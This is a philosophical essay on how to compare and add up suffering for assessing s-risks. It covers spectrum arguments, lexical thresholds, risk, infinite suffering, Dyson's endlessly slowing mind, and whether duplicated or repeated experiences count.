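The comparison can vary how long the suffering lasts instead of how many suffer. The philosopher Stuart Rachels's series, which Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, starts with one year of agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain that is slightly less intense still. After 25 steps, it reaches 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Larry Temkin's version starts with two years of torture, doubles the duration at each step, and ends with an annoying hangnail.

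Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through different kinds of harm up to mutilation and death. He points out that anyone who denies the first step must think one sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches.

The steps can be large enough to notice. Warren Quinn imagined a case where they are not, in which a man is wired to a device with 1,000 settings of electric current and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can never feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet he ends in agony. Norcross replies that if the man compared each setting with zero, there would be a first one at which he no longer reported feeling the same. Some steps must therefore make him less comfortable, even if he can't tell when it happens. *Spectrum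 arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer 2017) avoids this difficulty by making every step just large enough to feel.

Another complication is that temperature is an imperfect measure of suffering. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), Magnus Vinding considers a series that starts with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius and ends with 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees. Someone kept at 50 degrees for that long would suffer far more than mild discomfort, so the series doesn't end in mild suffering. This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but it doesn't affect versions that stipulate how the pain feels or that spread brief exposures over many people.

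### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and Rachels find each small step convincing, but they also think that two years of torture are worse than a hangnail of any length. Both judgements can be true only if transitivity is false. Rachels (1998) argues that it is false. Temkin is more cautious. According to Pummer, he thinks, on reflection, that several compelling beliefs are incompatible, and he is reluctant to give up any of them.

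One reason to reject transitivity is that how bad an outcome is may depend on what it is compared with. "Worse" would then differ from "heavier", which is transitive because each object has its own weight. When two pains are nearly equal in intensity, the longer one is worse. But agony is so much more intense than a hangnail that the difference amounts to one of kind, and duration stops mattering. Each step down the series from agony to a hangnail can therefore make things worse, even though the last outcome is better than the first.

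Cyclic rankings are a very serious problem for s-risk analysis. If A is worse than B, B is worse than C and C is worse than A, no formula can assign the three outcomes totals that match those rankings. Norcross illustrates the practical difficulty with a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

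Someone with circular preferences might also pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with what they started with. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that attempts to avoid such losses violate plausible norms of rationality. Pummer accepts transitivity but thinks this kind of argument for it fails.

Pummer's own objection is that rejecting transitivity doesn't avoid the implausible conclusion, because it follows without assuming transitivity. He compares two years of torture with pain at each level of intensity, and asks whether any duration of that pain would be worse. Three years of torture would be worse, but Temkin and Rachels say that no duration of hangnail pain would be. So there must be two neighbouring levels of intensity where some number of years at the higher level is worse than the two years of torture, but no number of years at the slightly lower level is.

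Someone who thinks that different factors matter in different comparisons could accept this result. But if they accept such a sharp boundary, they have less reason to reject transitivity, because they could deny Replacement at that boundary instead.

The judgements that conflict with transitivity may also be unreliable. Alex Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, suggests that they come from a mental shortcut based on similarity. When two pains are similar in intensity, people may ignore that difference and compare only the durations. When they compare the first and last pains in the series, the difference in intensity is too large to ignore. This explanation makes transitivity easier to keep, but it also weakens the support for Replacement, since people may find each small step obvious only because they disregard the small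 loss of intensity.

### Extreme suffering in a column of its own

Lexical views deny Replacement and keep transitivity. They represent total suffering as a pair of numbers, the first for extreme suffering and the second for milder suffering. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. An outcome with totals of (1, 0) is therefore worse than one with totals of (0, 10¹⁰⁰). A lexical view can still use the additive formula to calculate each number, but it cannot add suffering across the threshold between them.

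Vinding defends a view of this kind in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. His argument starts from people who judge, while they suffer, that nothing could outweigh what they are going through. One of his examples is Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for ten months against his will. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, but still maintained that no happiness could make up for the ordeal and that he should have been allowed to die.

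Vinding calls suffering "black" if the subject judges that it can't be outweighed, and calls other intense suffering "red". He would give absolute priority to preventing black suffering. If a being can't make such judgements, he would count its suffering as black when it is as intense as the black suffering of beings who can.

He accepts that a split second of black suffering is then worse than any duration of red suffering, though he concedes this is counterintuitive. He argues that the sufferers' own verdicts should be final, and they say that black suffering cannot be outweighed but red suffering can. He adds that the comparison is artificial, because real suffering fluctuates and becomes harder to bear, so a long period of red suffering would almost certainly contain some black suffering.

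Cowart judged that no amount of happiness could compensate for his suffering. However, it doesn't follow that his suffering was worse than any amount of somewhat milder suffering, a comparison he wasn't making. Someone could consistently hold that happiness can't outweigh either kind of suffering and still add the two kinds together.

A person might also judge a pain impossible to outweigh while it lasts, then take this back a second later. When each of two states seems worse than the other to the person in it, Vinding suggests relying on a later moment when someone remembers both. But that raises the same memory problems that affected the exchange rates between pains.

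### Where a threshold could lie

If a lexical view draws a line on a scale of intensity, one pain just above the line is worse than any number of pains just below it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is as obviously false as anything could be, and tries to make it harder to accept with an example that varies duration. The example starts with a ten-minute pain just above the line and replaces it with 100,000 equally intense pains that each last a second less. It repeats this for each new pain until every pain lasts one second, then replaces each one-second pain with a ten-minute pain just below the line. If every replacement makes things worse, the milder pains are together worse than the original one. A defender of the line must therefore deny either that 100,000 times as many victims can outweigh shortening a pain by one second, or that making a pain 600 times as long can outweigh a tiny loss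 of intensity.

A natural place for the line is where suffering becomes unbearable, meaning that the sufferer can no longer consent to it. Vinding considers it an advantage that this threshold depends on the person's whole state, so that the same intensity of pain might be bearable for an hour and then become unbearable. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), objects that even the colour of the light in a room might affect whether someone gives in. Changing the light, and so pushing one person over the threshold, could then be worse than torturing any number of people just below it.

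In *Headaches, Lives and Value* (2009), Dale Dorsey argues from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life. Fifty years of torture would ruin a life, so his view might imply that no number of headaches can outweigh that either. But the reason would be the ruined life rather than the pain itself, and it is unclear what his view implies for animals or for a few minutes of agony.

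Vinding denies that the line has to be sharp. Unbearability plausibly comes in degrees, and we can tell completely bearable suffering from completely unbearable suffering even if the border between them is vague. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad. A middle position is that badness rises ever more steeply towards the threshold, as in a graph by Aaron Bergman that Bentham's Bulldog discusses. For instance, if a pain of strength $x$ below 10 has a badness of $1/(10-x)$, then pains of strength 9, 9.9 and 9.99 have a badness of 1, 10 and 100. Badness doesn't jump from a small number to infinity, but still no number of pains at 9.99 equals one at 10.

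Almost everyone accepts an abrupt line between neutral states and bad ones. As the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, a state that is bad to even the slightest degree is worse than any number of neutral states. This comparison shows that a small difference can matter absolutely, but it doesn't explain why one should at the line of unbearability, since pains just below that line, unlike neutral states, contain badness that can add up.

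Sharp changes also occur in nature. Avi Parrack, a reader of Bentham's Bulldog, imagined starting with a thimble of water and repeatedly adding 100,000 times as much while warming it very slightly. At first there is more water each time, but eventually it all boils away. Bentham's Bulldog answers that water boils because heat triggers a physical process, whereas the badness of a pain isn't an effect that some further process has to trigger. That seems right about badness itself, but a physical process in the brain could still make the experience change abruptly. Then there would be no smooth series of pains, and the first premise would be false.

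### Lexical views without a single sharp step

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a lexical view doesn't need one pain to be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Vinding illustrates this in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) with a view on which some number of seconds of torment, perhaps three, is worse than any number of stubbed toes, though a single second is not.

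To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first stubbed toe counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, so the total never reaches 2. Each second of torment counts as 1.2, however many there are. Two stubbed toes (1.5) are then worse than one second of torment, and three separate seconds of torment (3.6) are worse than two consecutive seconds (2.4). But two seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes.

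The view still conflicts with Replacement, which is supposed to hold for any number of sufferers. It also makes the badness of a stubbed toe depend on how many other people have stubbed theirs, even in galaxies that have no contact. This violates the additive formula's assumption of separate contribution. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the view doesn't capture the original intuition very well. On the numbers above, three pains each as bad as the first stubbed toe would outweigh two seconds of torment.

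Ibrahim Dagher defends a more general version, bounded aggregation, in which the total for every kind of pain approaches a ceiling. The ceiling can rise smoothly with intensity, so no line has to separate mild pain from torture. But if torture has a ceiling too, once enough people are being tortured, another million victims add almost nothing to the total. The largest catastrophes would then all look about equally bad, which someone comparing s-risks could hardly accept. Exempting torture from the ceiling avoids this problem, but requires saying at what intensity the ceiling disappears.

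Other examples in Vinding's essay involve breadth. He suggests that enough mild pain might outweigh a severe headache alone, but that one combined with despair and other intense feelings might make a person's whole state unbearable. The parts of the experience would then matter partly because of their combined effect. This conflicts with summing over the phenomenal field, unless the combination also makes each feeling more intense.

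In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Elliott Thornley argues that lexical views about populations of good lives similarly imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations can't be ranked against each other. He argues that Archimedean views, on which enough quantity can always make up for quality, face an analogous dilemma, so avoiding thresholds may not remove every difficulty.

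### Whether suffering adds up if nobody feels the sum

One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post objects that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are isolated events that never form a "collective mountain of pain". Each person feels only one speck and nobody feels the total, whereas a torture victim feels all of the torture.

John Taurek went further and denied that suffering adds up across people. As Munoz (2022) describes his view in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, five people's headaches are no worse than a sixth person's headache. Otsuka thinks that such scepticism about numbers contradicts common sense but deserves to be taken seriously, because it starts from a widely shared unease about combining different people's claims.

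Nobody feels the sum of many people's pains, but the same is true of a long pain in one person. Someone who has a toothache all night feels only the present moment of it. If a total had to be felt in order to matter, a night of toothache would be no worse than a second of it. Taurek's defenders could answer that one person has to live through every moment of the night. That is a real difference, but it doesn't affect Rachels's and Temkin's versions of the spectrum argument, in which the same person has either the agony or the ages of mild pain.

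The view is also hard to combine with transitivity. Suppose one person's headache is exactly as bad as five other people's headaches, and also exactly as bad as the headaches of just four of those five. By transitivity, the five headaches are exactly as bad as the four, even though the fifth person is worse off and nobody is better off. Taurek could say that these outcomes can't be ranked precisely, rather than that they are equally bad, but the number of people would still be no reason to prefer one headache to five.

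On his view, the number of sufferers does not affect how bad an s-risk is, so the torture of 10²⁵ beings would be no worse than the torture of one other being. On a more moderate view, similar harms would add up across people, but trivial harms would not be weighed against grave ones. This fits common sense much better. But every step in the spectrum argument compares similar harms, so defenders of the moderate view still have to reject transitivity or find a threshold.

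### Tiny risks of torture

In practice, nobody chooses between certain torture and certain dust specks. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what someone with a lexical view should do about an action that would bring large benefits of lower priority but might cause the graver harm.

If avoiding even the smallest chance of extreme suffering takes priority over relieving any amount of mild suffering, very little is permissible, because almost any action could lead to extreme suffering. Bentham's Bulldog infers that, on this view, it would be wrong to scratch an itchy nose if this raised the chance of torture by one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If the priority holds only when the extreme suffering is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

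The remaining option is to set a limit on the acceptable probability of causing torture, say 1%. If two independent actions each have a 0.7% chance of causing torture, each is acceptable whether or not one performs the other, but performing both is forbidden because the chance that at least one causes torture is 1 − 0.993² ≈ 1.4%. Huemer considers combining all of one person's risks, or everyone's. In criminal trials, where the grave harm is punishing an innocent person, the proof needed to convict a defendant would then depend on how many other trials the same jurors, or all juries, had already decided.

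These results may be avoidable. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. The simplest policy is to minimise the expected amount of extreme suffering, which gives no special status to any probability. Vinding (2022) notes in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that one can't be sure an apparently mild pain is mild. If one in a billion such pains were extreme, ten billion of them would contain ten cases of extreme suffering on average, and preventing all ten billion would take priority over preventing one apparent case of torture.

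This policy still has the strange implication about the itchy nose, but that implication is less strange for someone choosing between s-risks, where vast amounts of extreme suffering are at stake anyway. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* explains that one can also give extreme suffering priority in practice without believing that mild suffering could never outweigh it.

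Another argument uses risk to compare outcomes directly. Imagine $N$ galaxies that don't affect each other, where $N$ is extremely large. In each one, either everyone on an Earth-like planet stubs a toe, or there is a 1 in $N$ chance that one person is tortured. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that the stubbed toes are clearly worse in any single galaxy. If what happens elsewhere doesn't affect that comparison, they are also worse across all the galaxies together. But across all the galaxies, the second option leads to one case of torture on average. The chance of at least one case is about 63%, and it would exceed 99.99% with ten times as many galaxies and the same chance in each. An enormous number of stubbed toes would therefore be worse than near-certain torture.

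The argument requires that a tiny enough risk of torture is better than a certain stubbed toe, and that separate galaxies can be judged separately. Lexical views reject the first claim, and views with a ceiling reject at least one of the two. Dagher says he would not prefer a tiny chance of torture to a certain pain slightly worse than a dust speck. He still finds arguments from risk the most worrying for his view, and gives the additive view a probability of about 0.4.

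Ordinary behaviour provides some support for accepting small risks of great harm. Norcross points out that most people think it is sometimes right to raise a speed limit, although a few people die so that many can travel more conveniently. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he argues similarly that one death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. It seems better for each of them to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than for all of them to have the headache, and one death is better than five million such risks, which would cause five deaths on average. These examples involve death, however, and people who accept small risks of dying may still think differently about torture.

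### Scope neglect and intensity neglect

Defenders of adding up suffering often say that intuitions about vast numbers are worthless. Bentham's Bulldog cites the finding that people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, which psychologists call scope neglect. If a billion dust specks in the eye feel hardly worse to us than a million, our sense that no number of them could be as bad as torture is weak evidence.

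Norcross makes the same point about time. If Temkin's series has a step for each letter from A to Y, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years of torture are the same proportion of a life that long as 2.6 minutes are of an eighty-year life. We can't imagine such a life, or a hangnail that lasts throughout it. Temkin replied that fewer steps might be enough, since only twelve small steps separate red from violet. Twelve doublings would make the hangnail last 8,192 years. But we can't use the colours to work out how many steps of pain there are, because there is no fact about how many years of green are as bad as one year of yellow.

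Vinding replies that we also neglect intensity, perhaps more severely. Everyone knows what mild discomfort is like, but people who feel fine can't grasp extreme suffering, which survivors of torture have called incomprehensible to others. He also points out that the studies of scope neglect compare larger and smaller amounts of the same harm, so they don't show that people misjudge comparisons between very different harms.

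His second point limits what the studies can prove, but his first is weaker than it looks. If torture is a trillion times as bad as we imagine, the additive formula requires a trillion times as many specks to match it. Neglecting intensity would make us underestimate the number of specks needed, but it gives no reason to think that no number is enough. Scope neglect only weakens the intuition that no number is enough, so the case that some number is enough depends on the spectrum argument.

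Vinding also offers an analogy with ugly art. Someone might think that ugly art is bad in itself but that no amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering, and it would be odd to blame this view on a failure to imagine enough of it. This is persuasive about art, but a series of small steps seems to lead from a dust speck to torture, whereas none seems to lead from an ugly painting to agony.

### An infinite amount of mild suffering

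The views differ most clearly when the number of specks is infinite:

| View | Infinitely many people with one speck each, compared with one person's torture |
|---|---|
| Additive formula | Worse, because the total is infinite |
| Lexical view | Less bad, because specks never count as extreme suffering |
| Ceiling on the total for specks | Less bad, if the ceiling is below the badness of the torture |
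| No adding across people | Less bad, because the specks are no worse than a single speck |
| Rejecting transitivity | Less bad in a direct comparison, though a series of worsening steps may lead from the torture to the specks |

Bentham's Bulldog defends the first answer by arguing that a mild pain is bad and infinitely many mild pains are infinitely worse, while torture is only finitely bad. But on the additive formula, infinitely many specks are also worse than fifty years of torture for each of 10²⁵ people, or for any other finite number. Some people who can accept that enough specks outweigh one case of torture may find this harder to accept. The argument from small steps needs only a very large finite number of specks.

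Vinding gives the opposite answer. In an essay on infinity published alongside his principle, he finds it more than plausible that one instance of torture is worse than infinitely many pinpricks. A finite universe with torture could therefore be worse than an infinite one with only mild pain. He says that some suffering may, in this sense, be infinitely bad. Taken literally, that would make two cases of torture no worse than one, since doubling infinity changes nothing. Counting extreme and mild suffering separately avoids this problem, because the number of torture cases can be 1 or 2 even when the amount of mild suffering is infinite.

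Refusing to add suffering across people doesn't settle whether endless mild pain is worse than a moment of extreme suffering when only one person is involved. On lexical views, the endless pain is still less bad, provided that it stays mild. That condition is very hard to meet over an infinite time. If each century of apparently mild pain had the same one-in-a-trillion chance of containing a moment of unbearable suffering, the expected number of such moments would be infinite.

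## Whether suffering could last for ever, and whether repeating it adds more

The additive formula can give an infinite total of suffering if one being suffers for ever, if suffering beings with finite lives follow one another without end, or if infinitely many beings suffer in an infinite space. Physics makes some of these cases much more likely than others.

Infinite space is the most plausible way for total suffering to be infinite. Bostrom (2006) points out in *Quantity of experience* that measurements at the time suggested a flat or open universe, which on the simplest assumptions about the shape of space contains infinitely many galaxies and planets. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) also finds it plausible that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many near-duplicates of every person. If even one planet in a trillion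 trillion has animals that suffer, an infinite universe already contains infinite suffering.

If there are infinitely many observers, people can probably affect very little of their suffering. Joe Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously in *On infinite ethics*, but says in a comment on the essay that the speed of light and entropy seem to limit our causal influence to a finite region. Suffering beyond that region is not action-relevant in Althaus and Gloor's sense, so it does not count towards an s-risk. Schwitzgebel is less sure of such a limit and thinks most of our actions may well have infinitely many effects, both good and bad.

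An endless succession of beings would need a source of energy that never runs out. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe, because matter and radiation thin out too fast. Beings might still arise by chance. Bostrom mentions random physical processes that have a tiny chance of producing a brain in any given state. If these went on for ever at a steady rate, brains would keep appearing after the last civilisation had died out, with nobody left to prevent their suffering.

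Endless suffering in one being is even harder to achieve, because a single mind would have to run for ever without using up its energy or breaking down.

### A mind that keeps slowing down

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed how a mind could have endless experience on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised, whatever it is made of. He also assumed that a suitable copy of a creature, running at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

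Felt time then passes at a rate proportional to temperature, while energy use is proportional to the square of temperature. Halving the temperature halves the number of moments a mind experiences per hour but cuts its energy use to a quarter, so each moment uses half as much energy. If the first felt year takes 1 unit of energy, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2 units.

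Cooling alone does not work, however. The maximum heat a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than its metabolic heat falls, so a mind that became too cold could no longer get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind is active for a shrinking fraction of the time but radiates heat all the time.

Suppose the temperature $T$ falls in proportion to $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is clock time, and the active fraction $g$ falls at the same rate. Total felt time $u$ and total energy use $E$ are then

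$$
u \propto \int g\,T\,dt \propto \int t^{-2p}\,dt, \qquad E \propto \int g\,T^{2}\,dt \propto \int t^{-3p}\,dt.
$$

Over endless time, the first integral is infinite if $p$ is at most 1/2, and the second is finite if $p$ is greater than 1/3, so any value in between gives endless felt time on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8, which makes felt time grow as the fourth root of clock time, so felt time doubles whenever clock time grows sixteenfold. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue for ever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

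Dyson was hoping for a universe in which life survives for ever, but the same scheme could keep a mind in pain. Clock time and felt duration can then disagree about whether its suffering is infinite. A hibernating mind feels nothing, so clock time should count only the active periods, which add up to $\int t^{-p}\,dt$. That integral is infinite whenever $p$ is at most 1:

| Value of $p$ | Energy needed | Active time by the clock | Felt time |
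|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 3/8 | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 3/4 | Finite | Infinite | Finite |

In the last row, a pain of constant intensity adds up to an infinite amount when measured in clock time but a finite amount when measured in felt duration. If the felt total is ten hours, the mind keeps approaching the end of the tenth hour but never reaches it.

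A mind that kept speeding up could fit infinitely many felt hours of pain into one clock hour, with the first taking half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour and so on. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes a cosmological theory of this kind, the omega-point theory, in which a universe of finite size and duration allows an unlimited number of computational steps. The theory requires the universe to collapse at the end, but observations show that its expansion is accelerating.

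### The effect of accelerating expansion

The universe's accelerating expansion is also a problem for Dyson's scheme. The simplest explanation for the acceleration is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. Krauss and Starkman point out that a universe dominated by such a constant has faint background radiation that never cools below a certain temperature. A mind can stay colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy.

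On Dyson's assumptions, one moment of experience costs an amount of energy equal to $kQT$, where $k$ is a physical constant and $Q$ measures the complexity of the mind. If the temperature can't fall below $T_{\min}$ and the energy supply is $E$, then

$$
\text{number of moments} \le \frac{E}{k\,Q\,T_{\min}}.
$$

The right-hand side may be enormous, but it is finite, so Krauss and Starkman's argument rules out endless suffering. They think life could in principle last for more than 10⁵⁰ years, which would still allow suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history.

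They also argue that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands for ever. The mind needs an alarm clock to wake it, and that uses energy too. Every alarm clock eventually breaks, and if nobody is awake to repair it, the mind never wakes up, which would end its suffering if it had been in pain.

According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, but he later defended its core by replacing digital computers with analog ones. An analog mind would presumably still need some energy for each moment, so it is hard to see how it could escape the minimum temperature. Whether the acceleration will continue depends on its unknown cause, which is called dark energy. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of incompatible models of dark energy and says that life eventually ends in most of them.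 Krauss and Starkman mention creating new "baby universes" and sending information into them as a possible escape, but they call this vastly more speculative than the rest of their discussion.

Endless suffering in a single being therefore looks unlikely on the physics of these sources, though not impossible.

### Why an endless mind may have to repeat itself

In principle, a computer can run with almost no energy loss if it works slowly enough and never erases anything. But Krauss and Starkman argue that a mind with finite memory must erase old data to make room for new, which produces heat. They therefore deny that life can be eternal, at least if it involves more than "eternal reshuffling of the same data". They do not consider such reshuffling to be life, although they allow that it might be nirvana. It might also be endless agony, if a mind could go through the same painful states again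 and again. They doubt that even the reshuffling could last in practice, because the computer would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings and start to waste energy.

A mind with finitely many possible states has to repeat itself if it never stops. With a million possible states, at least one must have occurred twice by step 1,000,001. If the mind is also deterministic and receives nothing new from outside, the same states will follow that one each time, and the mind will repeat the same cycle for ever. If chance plays a part, the order may keep changing, but at least one state will still recur infinitely often.

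A mind stored in 10¹⁵ bits has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, so even at a billion steps a second it could run for far more than 10¹⁰⁰ years before it had to repeat one. But it might repeat much sooner, and someone could deliberately run the same hour of a simulation again and again.

A mind could avoid repetition if its memory kept growing. Dyson found immortality with a finite memory highly unsatisfactory, and suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, the angle can be measured to more and more digits, so the memory grows with the logarithm of time. But a mind that changes for ever may not remain the same being. *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that an immortal faces either infinite repetition without memory or a limitless range of "unfathomable alien weirdness". In the second case, one being's endless suffering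 would become the suffering of a succession of beings. The additive formula would give the same total, because it adds up suffering across different beings.

In the first case, the total depends on whether exact repetition adds anything. Suppose one cycle lasts an hour and contains $C$ units of suffering. If every repetition counts in full, $n$ cycles contain $nC$ units, and the total grows without limit as the cycles continue. If repetition adds nothing, the total stays at $C$, so repeating the cycle forever is no worse than going through it once.

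Someone who thinks repetition adds nothing also has to define repetition. A mind that is only ever in state A or state B might go through AB, then AAB, then AAAB and so on. It enters no new state after the first two steps, but it never settles into a cycle. Its suffering is finite if only new momentary states count, but could be infinite if new sequences count as well.

### One pain or two

Bostrom discusses the closely related question of whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences that feel identical, or only one experience with two physical bases. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. Both views concern the number of experiences, which may differ from the number of persons.

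Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no pain-based objection to making the copy. Torturing someone would likewise add no suffering if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

The argument is stronger if the universe is infinite. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, all those experiences would exist whatever anyone did, so nobody could cause or prevent any pain. On Duplication, each act of torture adds another experience, so our actions can affect what happens. But the total is already infinite, so the additive formula gives the same result with or without the extra experience.

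Bostrom also thinks that Unification would undermine science. If the background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, nearly all observers measure 2.7, but in an infinite universe a few measure 3.1 by mistake. We trust our own measurement because correct readings are far more common. If all identical experiences counted as one, correct and mistaken readings would be about equally common, and our measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

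It also seems odd for someone's experience to depend on distant brains. On one reading of Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that already exists elsewhere. Nothing in your head would explain the change. A defender could say instead that the two brains share a single experience, so neither stops producing it. That avoids the oddity, but a second copy of a brain in agony would still add no pain.

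### The case for counting identical copies once

Arnold Zuboff was the only philosopher Bostrom could find who explicitly defended Unification. As Bostrom reports it, Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the same part of the other, and continues until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains at the start, you end up at the other end of the table, though you didn't move there at any step. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, and that their number is the same whether we say the brains moved or exchanged their matter.

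The view has more support in online discussions. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that you live in one of 100 identical simulations that never diverge. You can keep one running for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so someone who values each copy equally should be indifferent. Dai would choose to keep one for certain, because extra copies seem to add little. One commenter goes further, saying that torturing 50 identical copies of a mind is no different from torturing one, since the others are only "redundant information".

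Dai's intuition is about survival, where one copy may be enough to preserve what people care about, just as one copy can save a book from being lost. Pain serves no such purpose. If the 100 simulations were in endless agony, the first option would leave one suffering for certain, while the gamble would give a 99% chance of ending all the suffering. If extra copies add nothing, the gamble has a hundredth of the first option's expected suffering. Many people might prefer the gamble, but perhaps only because they want a good chance of ending the agony completely.

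*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* gives a different reason to ignore copies, which is that the number of physical copies of an experience may not be well defined. The post also points out a difficulty with ignoring them under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Ignoring copies would seriously undermine some of the most appealing explanations of why some outcomes are more probable than others.

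Near-copies are a problem for anyone who counts exact copies only once. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's *Duplicating the Universe* (2015) thinks an exact repeat of the universe adds nothing but an approximate repeat adds its full value. The smallest difference between two runs would then double the total. For a mind in an endless loop of agony, changing one barely noticeable detail in each cycle could turn a finite amount of suffering into an infinite one. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is a difficulty for the view. Counting near-copies only once as well would avoid the jump, but another commenter observes that farmed cows probably have almost indistinguishable experiences. A thousand suffering cows might then together suffer hardly more than one.

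### Repeating a pain at a later time

The arguments so far are mostly about copies that exist at the same time in different places. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether it matters if the copies exist one after another instead. In his thought experiment, a programmer can emulate Alice's whole life $N$ times in parallel on different computers or $N$ times in series on one computer. The emulations are deterministic and have no effect on the outside world. He points out that copying one emulation would probably be cheaper than scanning $N$ different people. By the same reasoning, copied suffering could be cheaper to create than varied suffering, so whether copies count may matter even for s-risks of finite length.

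One view in Kent's paper is that repeating Alice's life is futile because her life is already part of the universe after the first run. On this view, quoted in *Lorenzo's Shortform*, each further emulation adds no value, even though each Alice has the sense of appreciating her life. This is easier to accept for a life that seems complete than for an hour of agony. If the view also applied to pain, someone who had run that hour once could replay it for ever without making anything worse.

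In *Duplicating the Universe*, Schwitzgebel considers the possibility that a second run adds something, but less than the first. If each run of an agony added half as much as the one before, the total over endless runs would approach twice what the first run added. But the reasons for discounting a second run are things like the special value of being the first person on the moon, and the first run of an agony doesn't seem to have anything special that later runs lack.

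*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) makes a related argument against the philosopher Ben Bramble's view that purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes. If the same is true of pains, a life of eternal suffering can be just as good as a life of eternal pleasure. For example, two people might already have had every kind of pleasure and pain they will ever feel. If one then repeats the pleasures for ever and the other repeats the pains, neither eternity changes how well that person's life goes. If repeated pains add up, Bramble needs to explain why pleasures are different. Bramble's view is about pleasures that bring nothing new, which need not involve exactly the same brain states, but the objection applies at least as well to exact repetition.

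Bostrom says it would be odd if your experience depended on brains that existed millions of years ago, though he does not discuss endless suffering. If Duplication also holds for one brain at different times, every cycle of an endless agony adds the same amount of suffering, and the total is infinite.

It would be hard to count copies of a pain across time and copies across space by completely different rules. Suppose two identical pains, each lasting a second, occur in distant galaxies. According to relativity, some observers will find that they happen at the same time, and others that one ended long before the other began. A rule that counted simultaneous copies once and successive copies twice would give these observers different totals.

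In a single looping mind, however, all observers agree on the order of events, and each cycle causes the next. This makes the loop more like one long pain than a set of unconnected copies, and we normally think a longer pain is worse. Mogensen's example of a perfectly steady pain is a problem for anyone who denies that repeating a state can add suffering. On that view, a mind that stayed in exactly the same state for two seconds, or two centuries, would suffer no more than it did in the first instant.

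Exact repetition in time probably adds to the total suffering. One could deny this and still count an unbroken pain in full, by treating it as a single experience that gets longer and treating only a pain that stops and starts again as repetition. But then a moment of unconsciousness at the end of every cycle would reduce an infinite amount of suffering to the amount in one cycle, and it is hard to believe that such a short pause could make so much difference. The case for counting repetition in time seems somewhat stronger than the case for counting copies in space.

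### Fractions of an experience

If copies do count, their number may not always be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. An engineer slides a sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program. Bostrom argues that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because each half can then respond to its own inputs independently of the other.

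In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik reports that many people disagree, since the mind would not notice the insulation. He adds that no conservation law applies to consciousness, so one mind could become two without anyone adding anything to it.

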